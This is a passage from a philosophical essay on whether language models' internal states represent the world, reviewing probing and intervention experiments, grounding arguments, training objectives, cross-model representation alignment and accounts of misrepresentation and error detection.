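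New inputs are therefore enough to rule out an exact table, but ruling out an approximate one requires inputs whose surface similarities are misleading. The rotated tests use such inputs, because the nearest remembered codes lead to the wrong names. A critic could still suggest that GPT-3 matches inputs by their relations to the examples rather than by their codes, but a table that gives the right answers under any consistent arrangement of the names would be hard to distinguish from a rule.

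### Predicting orbits without gravity

A network can also learn a rule that works well but is not the one the researchers had in mind. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a transformer on 10 million simulated solar systems, each written as a sequence of positions. Its predictions for new systems were almost perfect, with an R² above 0.9999. The researchers wanted to know whether it had learned Newton's law of gravitation, on which the force between two bodies depends on their masses and the distance between them:

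F = G m₁m₂ / r²

If it had, it should learn to predict forces from very few examples. Vafa and colleagues trained it further on some true forces and had it predict others. They then used a program to search for a short formula that fit the predictions. On five samples of solar systems, the program found five different formulas, none close to Newton's. One made the force proportional to cos(cos(2.19 m₁)), which doesn't depend on distance. When the predictions came instead from a simple method with direct access to the masses, positions and velocities, the program found Newton's law every time.

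One objection to this experiment is that no network could work out a planet's mass from its positions, because the mass has almost no effect on the planet's orbit around a much heavier sun. Vafa and colleagues dealt with this by including two true forces from every test system in the extra training. Only the distance varies within a system, so the network could have scaled its other predictions from those two forces. They also trained a network on pairs of bodies with similar masses, and the formula was still wrong.

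In a related test on Othello, they assigned each board a 0 or a 1 at random, trained a network on 100 examples, and checked its answers for other sequences of moves. Two sequences that lead to the same board should get the same answer. On a scale where 1 is perfect, a transformer already trained on Othello games scored 0.703, and one without that training scored 0.708. The transformer already trained on Othello also tended to give the same answer for different boards that allowed the same legal moves.

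This need not conflict with the experiments in which editing Othello-GPT's encoded board changed its moves as the rules require, because a network could use a state to predict moves without relying on it to learn an arbitrary new task. Vafa and colleagues' results also include some evidence that training on games taught the transformer about the board. When they trained networks to judge which colour had more discs, the transformer already trained on games was right 95.6 per cent of the time, against 75.4 per cent for one that started from scratch. Their method measures how readily a network applies what it knows to new tasks, but a state doesn't have to be useful for new tasks to have content. For example, a frog's state may stand for food even if it affects nothing except snapping.

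Vafa and colleagues also gave a small version of the force test to three language models from 2025, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each received a planet's positions with ten force values and had to fill in the rest. Most of the answers were poor, although Newton's law must have appeared many times in the training data of all three models. The prompt did not identify the values as forces, so the models had to infer this.

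### Networks like Kepler and networks like Newton

*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) explains why the orbit network had failed to learn about force. Part of the problem was that the network received each coordinate as one of 7,000 separate labels, with no indication that label 3,001 is next to label 3,002. Liu and colleagues instead used ordinary numbers for the positions and added noise during training to stop small errors from building up.

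They then varied how many past positions the network could see. For short time steps Δt, Newton's laws give

next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × Δt².

If a planet moves from 10 to 12 along a line, it will reach 14 unless a force acts on it. If it reaches only 13.5, the force accounts for the missing 0.5. A network given only two positions can't predict the next one accurately without computing the acceleration, which depends on the force. A network given 100 positions can instead fit an ellipse to them, as Johannes Kepler did for the planets, and continue the curve.

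Results from linear probes were consistent with this. In the network that saw two positions, the probes recovered the force with an R² of about 0.999 and the shape of the ellipse with about 0.9. In the network that saw 100, they recovered the shape with about 0.998 and the force with about 0.9. Probing without interventions doesn't establish that either network used the recovered information.

The network that fits ellipses was also more accurate over long stretches. The ellipse is a real feature of the planet's path, so a network that fits it is still following content. The difference between the networks should matter when something unusual happens, such as a collision that knocks the planet into a new orbit. The network that uses two positions would need only two new ones to recover, while the other would still be using dozens from the old ellipse. Liu and colleagues suspect that networks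 which learn the force will cope better with unfamiliar cases, but they tested both kinds only on undisturbed orbits.

### People follow familiar content too

If any influence from familiar associations counted against having content, it would count against people too. In an experiment by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, people read about Linda, a bright, outspoken philosophy graduate who cares about social justice. Most judged that Linda was more likely to be a bank teller and active in the feminist movement than to be a bank teller. This can't be right, because if 5 in every 100 people like Linda are bank tellers, at most 5 in 100 are feminist bank tellers.

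Familiar content also affects how people judge arguments. Many people accept this argument because its conclusion is true: all roses are flowers, some flowers fade quickly, so some roses fade quickly. The argument is invalid because the flowers that fade quickly might not include any roses. By the same reasoning, some roses are tulips, because some flowers are tulips. Jonathan Evans and colleagues found in 1983 that people accepted 71 per cent of invalid arguments with believable conclusions, but only 10 per cent of those with unbelievable ones.

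*A Peek into Token Bias* (2024) tested language models on problems based on these two fallacies. It changed superficial words in the problems to see whether the models' answers changed. It concluded that the models of the time were not yet genuine reasoners, though by that standard many of the people in the original experiments were not genuine reasoners either.

Like the models in Zhou and colleagues' study, people can find abstract problems harder. In Peter Wason's selection task, people choose which of four cards to turn over to check a rule such as "if there is a vowel on one side, there is an even number on the other". Most get it wrong. Richard Griggs and James Cox found in 1982 that most people get it right when the rule is about who may drink beer and the cards show ages and drinks, even though the logic is the same.

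Nobody concludes from these experiments that people have no states that stand for bank tellers or roses, so some sensitivity to statistics can't show that a language model lacks such states. More informative questions are how often the model follows content when content and statistics conflict, and whether it does so more often when it has time to reason.

### The proofs of 2026

AI systems have since solved problems far harder than any in these tests. In November 2026 OpenAI released an AI-generated disproof of the polynomial Hirsch conjecture (discussed in Sophie Huiberts, *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*, November 2026). The conjecture concerns how many edges one must follow to get between two corners of a high-dimensional polyhedron. The disproof passed Lean, a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows by fixed rules. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*,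 djbinder (December 2026) counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems in mathematics as resolved within six months, during a wave of AI results. That is more than were resolved from 1992 to 2025.

The failures Wu cites therefore don't show what AI systems can do now. The new proofs also can't have come from an exact look-up table, because nobody had written them down before.

In one result, what people had written seems to conflict directly with what is true. In *The Mathocalypse*, Scott Aaronson (October 2026) describes AI-generated algorithms from OpenAI that multiply n-digit whole numbers in very slightly fewer than n log n steps. According to David Harvey's note on the algorithm (October 2026), experts widely believed that n log n was the best possible. A system that only repeated the prevailing view would not have looked for a faster algorithm.

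It is less clear what the proofs reveal about internal states, partly because a system may include a proof checker as well as a network. Suppose a network proposes a valid step 95 per cent of the time, and a proof needs 200 steps. The chance of getting them all right on the first try is about 1 in 28,500. If the checker tests each step and the network tries again after a failure, 200 valid steps take only about 211 attempts. A system could therefore never output an invalid step even if its network often produces them. The checker can't explain everything, though, because something else in the system has to select steps that lead towards the goal.

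A finished proof also doesn't show how the network found it. The network might have had states that stood for polyhedra and their corners, or many learned patterns about which steps tend to be fruitful, or both. Researchers would have to look inside the network to find out. Even if it had states that followed the mathematics, that wouldn't show that it also has states that follow the weather.

### Can a system learn causes from observations?

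Wu also makes a theoretical argument. Judea Pearl showed that observed statistics alone do not determine what causes what. Wu infers that training on such statistics is "in principle insufficient" to produce states that track causes.

The premise is correct, as an example with a barometer shows. Suppose someone keeps a record for 100 days:

| | Storm | No storm |
|---|---|---|
| Low reading | 40 | 10 |
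| High reading | 10 | 40 |

Storms occur on 80 per cent of the days with a low reading. If low readings caused storms, forcing the needle down every day would bring storms on 80 per cent of days. If the weather causes the readings, storms would still occur on 50 per cent of days. The record fits both possibilities equally well.

But language models don't learn only from records like this. They also read about people who forced the needle down and found that the weather stayed fine. The model learns to predict such a report like any other text, but the report describes an intervention. Text is full of experiments, repairs, recipes and accidents, as well as direct statements about what causes what. Pearl's result is about what follows from observations of the barometer and the weather, and it doesn't apply to text that includes the outcomes of interventions. Many current models also intervene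 during training, for example by changing a program and running it to see what happens.

In Pearl's theory, observations can also be enough when a system makes suitable assumptions about how the data arose. Isaac Newton, for example, could not experiment on the planets. Liu and colleagues' network learned to encode force from observed positions alone, once they restricted it to the two most recent positions.

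A model may be able to learn about causes without having done so. Yetman cites a 2023 study by Lampinen and colleagues as evidence that language models can infer causal links they haven't seen. Pearl's work doesn't settle whether a particular model does this in a particular case, and answering that takes experiments.

### What would settle a case

A convincing demonstration would use a case where content and statistics conflict, and would intervene on the internal state in question. With the story about the cold July, for example, researchers would first test the model's behaviour by checking that it predicts sledges and frozen lakes in July and beaches in January. They would need many such stories, with different months and invented countries, and versions in which the seasons follow no consistent pattern, like the random colours in Patel and Pavlick's test.

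Next they would look for a state that encodes the season in the story and another that encodes the name of the month. The two are hard to separate in ordinary text because July is a summer month in most English writing. In these stories, July is a winter month in the cold country, so a probe that detects winter rather than the month's name should respond to July there and not to July elsewhere.

Finally, they would edit each state separately. Changing the season from winter to summer should replace the sledges with beaches and change what the characters wear and whether they light a fire, but the month should still be July. Changing the month's name should leave the season and these details as they were. If both edits worked in stories unlike any the model had seen, associations with the word "July" could not explain the results. If changing the name also replaced the sledges with beaches,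 the model would be relying at least partly on those associations, and the size of the effect would indicate how much.

The experiments on Othello-GPT come closest to this standard, since Li and colleagues' edits also worked for boards that no legal game can reach. For large language models, the experiments that set content against statistics are mostly separate from those that intervene on internal states. Patel and Pavlick found that GPT-3 followed the rotated compass, but they did not look for the internal states responsible. Lindsey and colleagues found and edited the internal states for Texas, but in a case where the facts and the usual associations agree.

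## Are the states about the world or only about text?

Suppose a language model passes every test with the stories about a cold July. It predicts sledges, and when researchers edit its state for the season, it predicts beaches instead. A sceptic could accept this and still say that the state stands for a pattern in how people write about winter, not for winter itself, because everything the model learned about winter came from text.

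### The octopus argument

Emily Bender and Alexander Koller gave this doubt its best-known form in a 2020 thought experiment. Two English speakers are stranded on separate islands and write to each other by undersea telegraph cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English, but it is good at spotting patterns, and after listening for a long time it can predict which signals will follow which. It then cuts the cable and answers one of the islanders itself, with replies that resemble those the other islander would have sent. It responds sensibly to a message about coconuts, although it has never been able to connect the signal for "coconut" with a coconut. Bender and Koller conclude that a system trained only on the form of language can't learn what the language means.

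They also expected the octopus to fail if the islander asked for something new, such as instructions for building a coconut catapult. Language models now answer questions like this plausibly. But the doubt remains in the version that Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) discuss in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, where the islanders may never notice the switch.

Bender and Koller were asking whether a model understands language. To show that a model's internal states aren't about anything outside text, their argument needs two assumptions:

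- A state can be about coconuts only if it has a causal or informational connection with coconuts.
- A connection that runs through other people's words doesn't count.

Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that a system can have states about the world even if it learns about the world only from other people's words. Most people have never been near enriched uranium, but they can think about it because they have heard or read about it. Text carries information about the world because people who live in the world wrote it, and training passes that information on to a language model. But Williams (2025) notes in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* that people often write about things that are absent, past or imaginary, so the word "coconut" is a poor sign that there is a coconut nearby. This is a serious problem for theories on which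 a state is about whatever is present when it occurs. It is less serious for general facts, since what people write about where coconuts grow does depend on where coconuts grow.

An older version of the problem concerned programs that manipulate symbols by explicit rules. In 1990 Stevan Harnad imagined someone trying to learn Chinese from nothing but a Chinese–Chinese dictionary. Each definition would lead only to more unknown symbols. Harnad called this the symbol grounding problem and proposed to solve it by linking symbols to sensory representations. Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that linking the word "dog" to a stored image of a dog connects one internal state with another and doesn't explain why the image is about dogs. They think the same problem arises for the vectors in neural networks, and that only referential grounding, which connects a state to the thing itself, solves it. Cojocariu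 (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?*, agrees that referential grounding is the relevant kind but holds that the problem remains unsolved.

### Maps in the hippocampus

The other assumption would be false if a state could be about something by being similar to it in structure. A structural correspondence maps internal states onto outside things so that relations among the states mirror relations among the things. The two sets of relations can differ in kind. On a paper map, distance stands for distance, but in a brain the strength of a connection might stand for distance.

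The standard biological example is the place cells of the hippocampus, a part of the brain involved in memory and navigation. Each cell fires most when the animal is in a particular place, and cells for neighbouring places tend to excite each other strongly. Suppose a corridor passes through A, B and C in that order. If activity starts in A's cell while the rat is sitting still, it will reach B's cell before C's. In several models of route planning, the brain uses this spread to find the shortest way to a goal. If the connections had the places in the wrong order, the rat would plan a bad route.

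Structural correspondences are so easy to find that, if they were enough for representation, almost everything would represent almost everything else. For example, we can pair any four neurons with any four islands and define a relation that holds between two neurons exactly when a ferry runs between their islands. The neurons then correspond structurally to the ferry network, but nobody would say that they represent it.

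Most supporters of this approach therefore require the system to exploit the correspondence. Williams, following Shea, distinguishes two conditions. First, the processing must be sensitive to the relation among the internal states. Slight differences in colour among neurons, for example, might happen to match something in the world, but nothing in the brain responds to those differences. Second, the system's success must depend on how well the relation matches what the states are supposed to represent. Distances among a frog's brain states might by chance match distances among asteroids in another galaxy, but the match would not help explain how the frog catches flies.

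### Colours, dates and capital cities

Researchers have found many correspondences in language models. In 2021 Mostafa Abdou and colleagues compared activations for colour words in BERT and two similar models with CIELAB, a coordinate system in which nearby colours look alike to people. Words for similar colours tended to produce similar activations, and the match was modest but statistically significant. Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark decoded the coordinates of places from Llama-2's activations and found that the activations also reflected the order of events in time.

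Williams offers another explanation of such findings. The model may rely on a match between its states and the way people use colour words, which in turn reflects how the colours look. The match with the colours themselves would then be a side effect that doesn't explain the model's success. Karkada and colleagues' circle of months and Barenholtz's rough geography both came from word counts, which makes this a real possibility. These results show that text contains the required structure, but not which structure a language model relies on.

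There is some evidence that processing is sensitive to relations between activations. Jack Merullo, Carsten Eickhoff and Ellie Pavlick (2024) found that when models answer questions about capital cities, certain layers turn "Poland" into "Warsaw" by adding a particular vector to the activation. When they added the same vector in other contexts, it tended to turn "China" into "Beijing" and "Somalia" into "Mogadishu". But often it only moved the capital up the list of likely words, and in 37 per cent of cases it did nothing. Even when it worked, the relation could have been between countries and cities or between their names.

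Chen and colleagues (2023) altered a correspondence directly. They trained probes to read latitude and longitude from two models' activations, then pushed the activation for a city towards or away from its correct coordinates. Pushing it away made the models much worse at naming the city's country, while pushing it closer helped only slightly. Williams thinks this is the right kind of experiment but has two reservations. The models had only learned to predict text, so their success should be measured by how probable their answers are, not by whether those answers are true. The researchers also didn't compare this effect with the effect of altering the activations' correspondence to patterns of words.

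That comparison needs cases where the facts differ from what word pairs would suggest. Canberra is the capital of Australia, for example, but "Australia" probably occurs more often with "Sydney". Researchers could adjust a layer so that its relations better fit either the true list of capitals or the word-pair frequencies, and see which change improves the model's performance more. This would test whether the model relies on word pairs, but it couldn't rule out every explanation in terms of text. "Canberra" is presumably the most probable next word after "The capital of Australia is", so a model that follows the statistics of whole sentences will usually give the correct capital too.

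### What pretraining and later tuning reward

If a state's content depends on how it helps a system succeed, we need to know what counts as success. Williams imagines that Poland moves its capital to Kraków and few people hear about it. Nobody retrains the language model, so it still answers "Warsaw". That answer is now wrong if the model's task is to name the capital, but it is still right if the task is to give the most probable next word, because people continue to write "Warsaw".

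Like Shea, Williams identifies a model's task by asking what its training stabilised. Pretraining, the next-word training that usually comes first, rewards a model for predicting common falsehoods in the text. The task of a model with only pretraining is therefore to produce probable text.

A model could still use facts about the world to that end. It might, for instance, imitate someone who is bad at geography by starting from the correct capitals and introducing plausible mistakes. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that efficient prediction sometimes favours such methods, because there are many more ways to state facts than there are facts. Suppose a text names the capitals of 50 countries, each in 1,000 different ways. A model that memorised every sentence would have to store 50,000 sentences, while one that stored the capitals separately from the sentence patterns would need only 50 capitals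 and 1,000 patterns. Othello-GPT is their main example of a network that learned to track the source of its data in this way. They expect the argument to apply to text only in limited domains, since most text doesn't follow rules as strict as those of a game.

However, the argument from efficiency doesn't show that the states are about the world. The saving would be the same whether the 50 stored items were facts about countries and cities or pairs of words.

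Later tuning offers a more direct connection. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, raters compare pairs of answers to the same prompt. Developers use these judgements to train a second network, the reward model, to predict which answers people will prefer, and then adjust the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. Developers often ask raters to prefer answers that are helpful, harmless and honest, so the process can reject a fluent and probable answer because it is false or unsuitable. On Williams's account, a model tuned in this way can acquire the task of giving true answers.

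Coelho Mollo and Millière go further, arguing that if tuning preserves a state because the information it carries about the world helps the model give true answers, the state has the function of carrying that information. The state then refers to the world whether or not anyone interprets the model's output. The model can still make many mistakes, because the state's function depends on why tuning preserved it, not on how often it performs that function. They don't claim that such a model understands anything or is conscious.

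Schüle doubts that this kind of tuning makes much difference. He thinks it controls a model's output without significantly changing its internal representations, and that earlier GPT models had similar semantic abilities before developers introduced it. This doesn't refute a history-based theory, because tuning can give an old state a new function by preserving it. But tuning does this only if it preserves the state because of the information the state carries. If the state would have survived whatever answers the raters preferred, tuning gave it no new function.

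Raters can also approve of false answers. If most of them believed that Sydney was Australia's capital, tuning would reward "Sydney". One could say that the model's task is only to please raters, just as one could say that a frog's task is only to catch dark specks. Coelho Mollo and Millière could reply, in line with Shea's view of the frog, that raters who know the facts or look them up approve of an answer partly because it is true, so its truth helps explain why the states behind it survived. This reply is convincing for capital cities, but not for subjects on which the raters are mostly guessing.

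### Images, robots and checked answers

Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that a model doesn't need a camera or a body for its states to be about the world, because tuning on text can be enough. They also argue that neither a camera nor a body is sufficient. Suppose engineers trained a model to predict recordings of many people's sensory and motor signals. The model would have far more information about the world than a language model has, but still no direct contact with it. Its training would reward it for predicting the signals, which raises the same question of whether its states are about anything beyond them.

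They apply this reasoning to CLIP, a model that learns to match pictures with captions, and judge it a poor candidate for referential grounding. This seems too strict given what they say about Othello-GPT. If predicting moves can select for states that track the board, matching pictures with captions could select for states that track what is in the pictured scene.

Their argument about bodies is more persuasive. In the robot SayCan, a language model breaks an instruction such as "clean up the spill" into steps, and a separate system carries them out. The robot's successes and failures never change the language model, so attaching it to the robot gives its states no new function. By contrast, engineers trained RT-2 to turn images and instructions directly into robot actions. Its training could select for states that carry information about objects because that information helps the robot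 handle them. In a later blog post, also called *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière add the examples of Google's Gemini Robotics models and Physical Intelligence's π-series, which engineers also train on combinations of images, language and movement.

Reinforcement learning on checked answers is now also a large part of training. A program compares the model's answer to a mathematical problem with the correct one, or runs its code against a set of tests. The reward then doesn't depend on what a rater believes or on what people usually write. If many people make the same mistake in a calculation, pretraining rewards the model for repeating the mistake, whereas the checker penalises it. On a theory like Shea's, this gives a model's states a better claim to be about numbers or programs than training on raters' approval could. It does much less to make them about coconuts.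 Tests can also miss errors in the code, so the reward is partly for passing the tests rather than for writing correct code.

Training a model to act with tools widens the range of things its states could be about. Suppose the model's task is to delete a file, and the reward depends on whether the file is gone. A state that carries information about whether the file exists helps the model decide what to do, and training can preserve it for that reason. The octopus, by contrast, never learned from what happened when an islander acted on its messages.

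Coelho Mollo and Millière point out that such systems also make it harder to say what has the content. An agent may combine several language models with an external memory and programs it runs. If a note in the memory records that the file is missing, the content might belong to the note, to the model that reads it or to the whole agent. They also suggest that a model's states could be about features of the world that matter for its rewards but that people have no concepts for.

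Wojciech Kryszak, a reader of the post, objected that engineers also adjust simple controllers, such as those that regulate a machine's temperature, until they work well. If selection for successful behaviour is enough to give states content, the states of these controllers would have content too. Supporters can accept this for some controllers, since Shea already attributes content to a cart that does little more than subtract one number from another. Anyone who finds that absurd will want a theory with stricter requirements for content, which would have to apply to animals as well.

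### Do all networks converge on one reality?

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, by Minyoung Huh and colleagues, addresses the question by comparing vision models with language models. A vision model can learn from photographs alone, and a language model can learn from text alone. If both arrange things in the same way, the similarity presumably comes from the world that people photograph and write about. Huh and colleagues gave this explanation for their finding that the two kinds of model agree more as language models become more capable.

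To compare two networks, researchers give one a set of photographs and the other their captions. For each network they make a table, called a kernel, of how similar its activations are for every pair of items i and j. If f(i) is the activation for item i, a common choice is

K(i, j) = f(i) · f(j).

They can then compare this table with the other network's table, L. One standard measure, linear centred kernel alignment (CKA), first subtracts averages from the activations and then calculates

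CKA = Σ K(i, j) L(i, j) / √(Σ K(i, j)² × Σ L(i, j)²),

where each sum covers all the pairs. The result is 1 if the tables are the same apart from their scale. The networks don't need activations of the same length, since only the tables have to match.

Huh and colleagues' main evidence came from a simpler measure, mutual nearest neighbours. For each of 1,024 photographs, they found the ten others that the vision model treated as most similar. They did the same for the captions with the language model, then counted how many of the ten photographs appeared in both lists. If the lists share three on average, the score is 0.3.

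Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, identified two reasons why bigger networks can appear more alike than they are. One is that their activations contain more numbers. Long random vectors are almost at right angles to each other, so in each network every item resembles only itself, which makes the two networks' tables of similarities between items look alike. For random activations of d numbers, compared on n items, linear CKA is roughly d/(n + d). With 1,024 items, two unrelated sets of activations score about 0.2 if each activation has 256 numbers and about 0.8 if each has 4,096. Real activations aren't random, but the same effect inflates their scores.

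The other reason is the number of layers. Researchers usually compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match. Two 12-layer networks give 144 chances of a high score, and two 40-layer networks give 1,600.

Gröger and colleagues corrected for both by shuffling the captions among the photographs. They repeated the whole comparison many times, including the choice of the best pair of layers, to find the score that unrelated items rarely exceed. Then they rescaled the real score so that this threshold became 0 and perfect agreement remained 1. For example, if the real score is 0.6 and the threshold is 0.5, the corrected score is (0.6 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5), or 0.2.

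Gröger and colleagues applied this correction to 204 pairs of vision and language models. Linear CKA had a correlation of 0.86 with the language model's capability before the correction and 0.45 afterwards, and the corrected scores no longer rose systematically with size. The correlation for mutual nearest neighbours stayed near 0.85. As capability increased, the two models' representations became more similar in which items are close to each other, but not in how far apart the items are. Gröger and colleagues describe this as a refinement of Huh and colleagues' hypothesis, not a refutation.

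Researchers have since disputed how much agreement remains. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) found that the agreement isn't limited to close neighbours. For each model, the team linked all the items into one network with the shortest possible total length, and the networks from different models increasingly linked the same items. The trend faded when the team also required the lengths of the links to match.

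Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, were more sceptical. With only 1,024 items to choose from, two models may pick the same neighbour of a car because there are few other cars. With millions, the vision model might choose a car photographed from the same angle, while the language model chooses a caption about the same make. The score for one pair of models fell from 0.135 with 1,024 items to 0.008 with 15 million, which is less than one shared neighbour in a hundred. Pairs of models of the same type didn't show this fall. Koepke and colleagues concluded that vision and language models share broad categories but arrange the details differently.

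Agreement also depends on the captions. In *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues, 2026), newer language models did agree more with vision models as their general knowledge improved, provided the captions were clear and informative. Agreement had no significant link with skill at mathematics. The best agreement scores between vision and language models were just above 0.3, compared with about 0.5 for two models of the same type. *Platonic Representations under Lossy Observations* (2026) reports that language models differ in how consistently they encode different captions of the same scene, and that correcting for this changes which of them agree most with vision models.

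The remaining agreement between language and vision models is reasonable evidence that language models' states mirror some of the world's structure. But Williams's alternative explanation also allows for that. If text mirrors the world and a language model's states mirror text, those states will match a vision model's to some extent, whether or not the language model exploits the match.

In their own criticism of the hypothesis, Landau and Keren apply the disjunction problem to measures of alignment. These measures depend only on which inputs produce similar activations. Suppose two vision models both group horses in poor light with dogs. Both might represent these animals as dogs and be wrong, or both might have a state that stands for "dog or badly lit horse" and be right. The alignment score is the same either way. It would even fall if only one of the models learned to recognise the horses,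 although that model would then be more accurate. Landau and Keren think researchers should instead find out what the states do in each network and how they contribute to its success or failure at particular tasks.

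## Can a network be wrong by its own standards?

A language model asked for the capital of Australia may answer "Sydney". The answer is false, but it doesn't show what went wrong inside the model. A state in the model may represent Sydney as the capital. Or the model may represent the capital correctly but be writing dialogue for a character who is bad at geography. Or some part of the model may have detected that "Sydney" was wrong without preventing the answer.

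Misrepresentation, false output and registering an error can each happen without the others. When the commuter takes a neighbour's hose for rain, the state in their brain that stands for rain is a misrepresentation. If they call out "it's raining", that is a false output. They register the error when they open the door, see a clear sky and put the umbrella back. But the commuter might say it was raining as a joke, without misrepresenting the weather, or might walk to the station without looking up and never register the error.

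### Does Wu's third mark ask too much?

Wu requires that misrepresenting be "a failure condition recognized within the system's own organization". Taken literally, "recognized" means that the system must register the error. A frog that keeps snapping at pellets and never learns to avoid them would then have no states with content. Yet Wu also says the notion covers the biological representations of teleosemantics, and the frog's visual state is the standard example of such a representation.

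A weaker reading removes the conflict. It requires the standard to come from the system's own organisation, whether or not the system detects a failure to meet it. Shea's cart meets this requirement because its history of charging at position 10 makes stopping at 7 a failure, although no part of the cart detects the failure.

The two readings call for different evidence. To show that a standard belongs to a system, researchers need to know what its states do and how they came to do it. To show that the system registers an error, they need to find something inside it that responds to the error and affects what happens next.

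### Harding and Yetman on misrepresentation

For Harding, an activation need only be capable, in principle, of misrepresenting a property. Researchers test this by correcting the activation and checking whether the output improves on a chosen task. Harding doesn't require either kind of registration, or a standard that belongs to the system. Harding also distinguishes misrepresenting a property from not representing it at all. A network whose activations carry no information about parts of speech doesn't misrepresent "waltzes" as a verb.

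Yetman leaves misrepresentation off the list of criteria for representation because of two examples, a map of Toronto that its owner reads upside down and another that is right only about the highways. The examples are meant to show that a map's accuracy does not by itself explain whether its user succeeds or fails. If that is right, a test for representation need not mention misrepresentation.

These examples are weaker against Harding than they look, because Harding requires only that a state could be wrong. Both maps could be wrong, and the highway map is wrong about the side streets. Harding's test also gives sensible results for them. The upside-down reader's map is accurate, so it has nothing to correct and the fault must be in how it is read. Correcting the side streets on the highway map wouldn't help the highway driver, but it would help someone looking for a house.

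On Harding's test, whether the map in the last case misrepresents the side streets depends on where the driver is going, although the map stays the same. Yetman objects that having a map of Toronto should help explain a trip between any two points in the city. It seems better to say that the map is wrong about the side streets all along, and that the task determines whether the error matters.

Yetman also points out that knowledge is a representational state that can't misrepresent, since nobody can know something false. But the same state can misrepresent when it doesn't count as knowledge. A person who knows that the bus leaves at 9:05 could be in the same state on a day when the timetable had changed, and it would then be a false belief.

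Harding's requirement therefore still holds, but it leaves open whose standard the network fails to meet. *Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp (Part I)*, a dialogue on an internet forum, raises this problem for researchers who study the internals of language models. If the standard that shaped a model was only to predict text, a false answer may not be an error by that standard.

### Bickhard's criterion

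The philosopher Mark Bickhard thinks that even a standard set by a system's history isn't enough. He shares the worry that history makes no difference to what a working system does now, and concludes that an animal would have no access to content fixed by its history.

Bickhard's own account starts from the fact that animals learn from their mistakes, so they must be able to register some of them. They can do this by comparing what they were prepared for with what happens next. They can't check a representation against the world itself, because they have access to the world only through their representations. A frog that flicks out its tongue is prepared to swallow. If it misses, there is nothing to swallow, and the mismatch occurs within the frog. Bickhard thinks representation begins with anticipations like this one, which can turn out false in a way the animal itself can detect. Without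 the possibility of being wrong, nothing could count as right for the animal.

A frog that swallows a pellet gets what it was prepared for, at least at first. Fodor thought that frogs cannot recover from this mistake, whereas people who take a shadow for a dagger usually can. If he was right, Bickhard's criterion has the odd implication that the frog's state isn't wrong about the pellet.

*Error detection is not necessary for representation* argues that the criterion is too strong because it excludes the representations that explain visual illusions. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two equal lines look unequal because of the arrowheads at their ends. They still look unequal after the viewer has measured them, so the visual system doesn't correct the mistake. A defender of Bickhard could reply that the viewer can detect the error with a ruler. But an animal that saw the illusion and couldn't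 measure the lines would presumably misrepresent them in the same way.

The criterion can also seem too weak. Shea's cart constantly registers its distance from its goal, but this is different from registering that its state for position is wrong. With the fault that makes it stop at 7, the cart registers no remaining distance, and nothing inside it signals a problem.

Bielecka and Miłkowski (2024) offer a way to draw this distinction in *Representationalism and rationality*. Simple feedback can adjust a system without being sensitive to what its states are about. More complex systems check a state against several sources. Suppose the cart also counts the turns of its wheels. When it stops at 7, the faulty state gives 10 and the wheel count gives 7. These differ by 3, so at least one of them is wrong, and the cart could detect this without anyone watching. With a third source, it could often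 tell which one.

Bielecka and Miłkowski also defend a more modest role for error detection. In their example, Alice waits at a stop for the 9:05 bus, unaware that the operator cancelled the service the day before. She isn't irrational, and the best explanation of her failure is that she represents the bus as coming. If she learns from the mistake, her success improves because her representation becomes more accurate. They take this as evidence that the contents of her states are real. That seems the right use for Bickhard's idea. Registering and correcting errors is strong evidence that a system's states have content, but its states may have content even if it doesn't do this.

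Bickhard's further requirement would be harder for any current network to meet, because he traces all standards of this kind to the activities by which living things keep themselves going. A bacterium that swims away from sugar risks starving, so the failure matters to its continued existence. A language model doesn't have to do anything to stay in existence, so on this view its mistakes are failures only for the people who use it.

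### How brains signal errors

Some of the best evidence that animals register errors comes from neurons that release dopamine. In 1997, Wolfram Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague described recordings from monkeys that learned to expect juice after a signal. At first the neurons fired when the juice arrived. After learning, they fired at the signal instead, and if the juice then failed to arrive, their firing dropped below its normal rate at the moment it was due. In its simplest form, the quantity they appear to signal is

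prediction error = reward received − reward expected.

If a monkey expects 0.8 units of juice and gets none, the error is −0.8. A learner that adjusts its expectation by a tenth of the error will next expect 0.72.

The brain also responds to mistaken actions. When people press the wrong key in a fast task, electrodes on the scalp pick up a negative voltage that peaks within about a tenth of a second. In 2001, Sander Nieuwenhuis and colleagues had people look away from a flash, which is hard because the eyes tend to jump towards it. People didn't notice many of their mistaken glances, but the early signal was about as large for unnoticed mistakes as for noticed ones. A later signal was much stronger when people noticed the mistake. Some later studies found that the early signal does depend on awareness, but the experiment illustrates why registering an error and reporting it need separate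 tests.

Other animals can't report their errors in words, so researchers record their brain activity and observe their behaviour. In 2008, Adam Kepecs and colleagues trained rats to choose a side based on which of two odours in a mixture was stronger. While the rats waited for a reward, the firing of some neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, predicted whether the choice had been right. In a related task, rats that could stop waiting and start a new trial did so more often when they had probably chosen wrongly.

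Training a language model also uses an error signal, but the training program calculates it and changes the model accordingly. When people later use the model, nobody supplies the correct next word. If the model registers an error then, it must do so through its own activations or the text it receives.

### What guessing rates leave open

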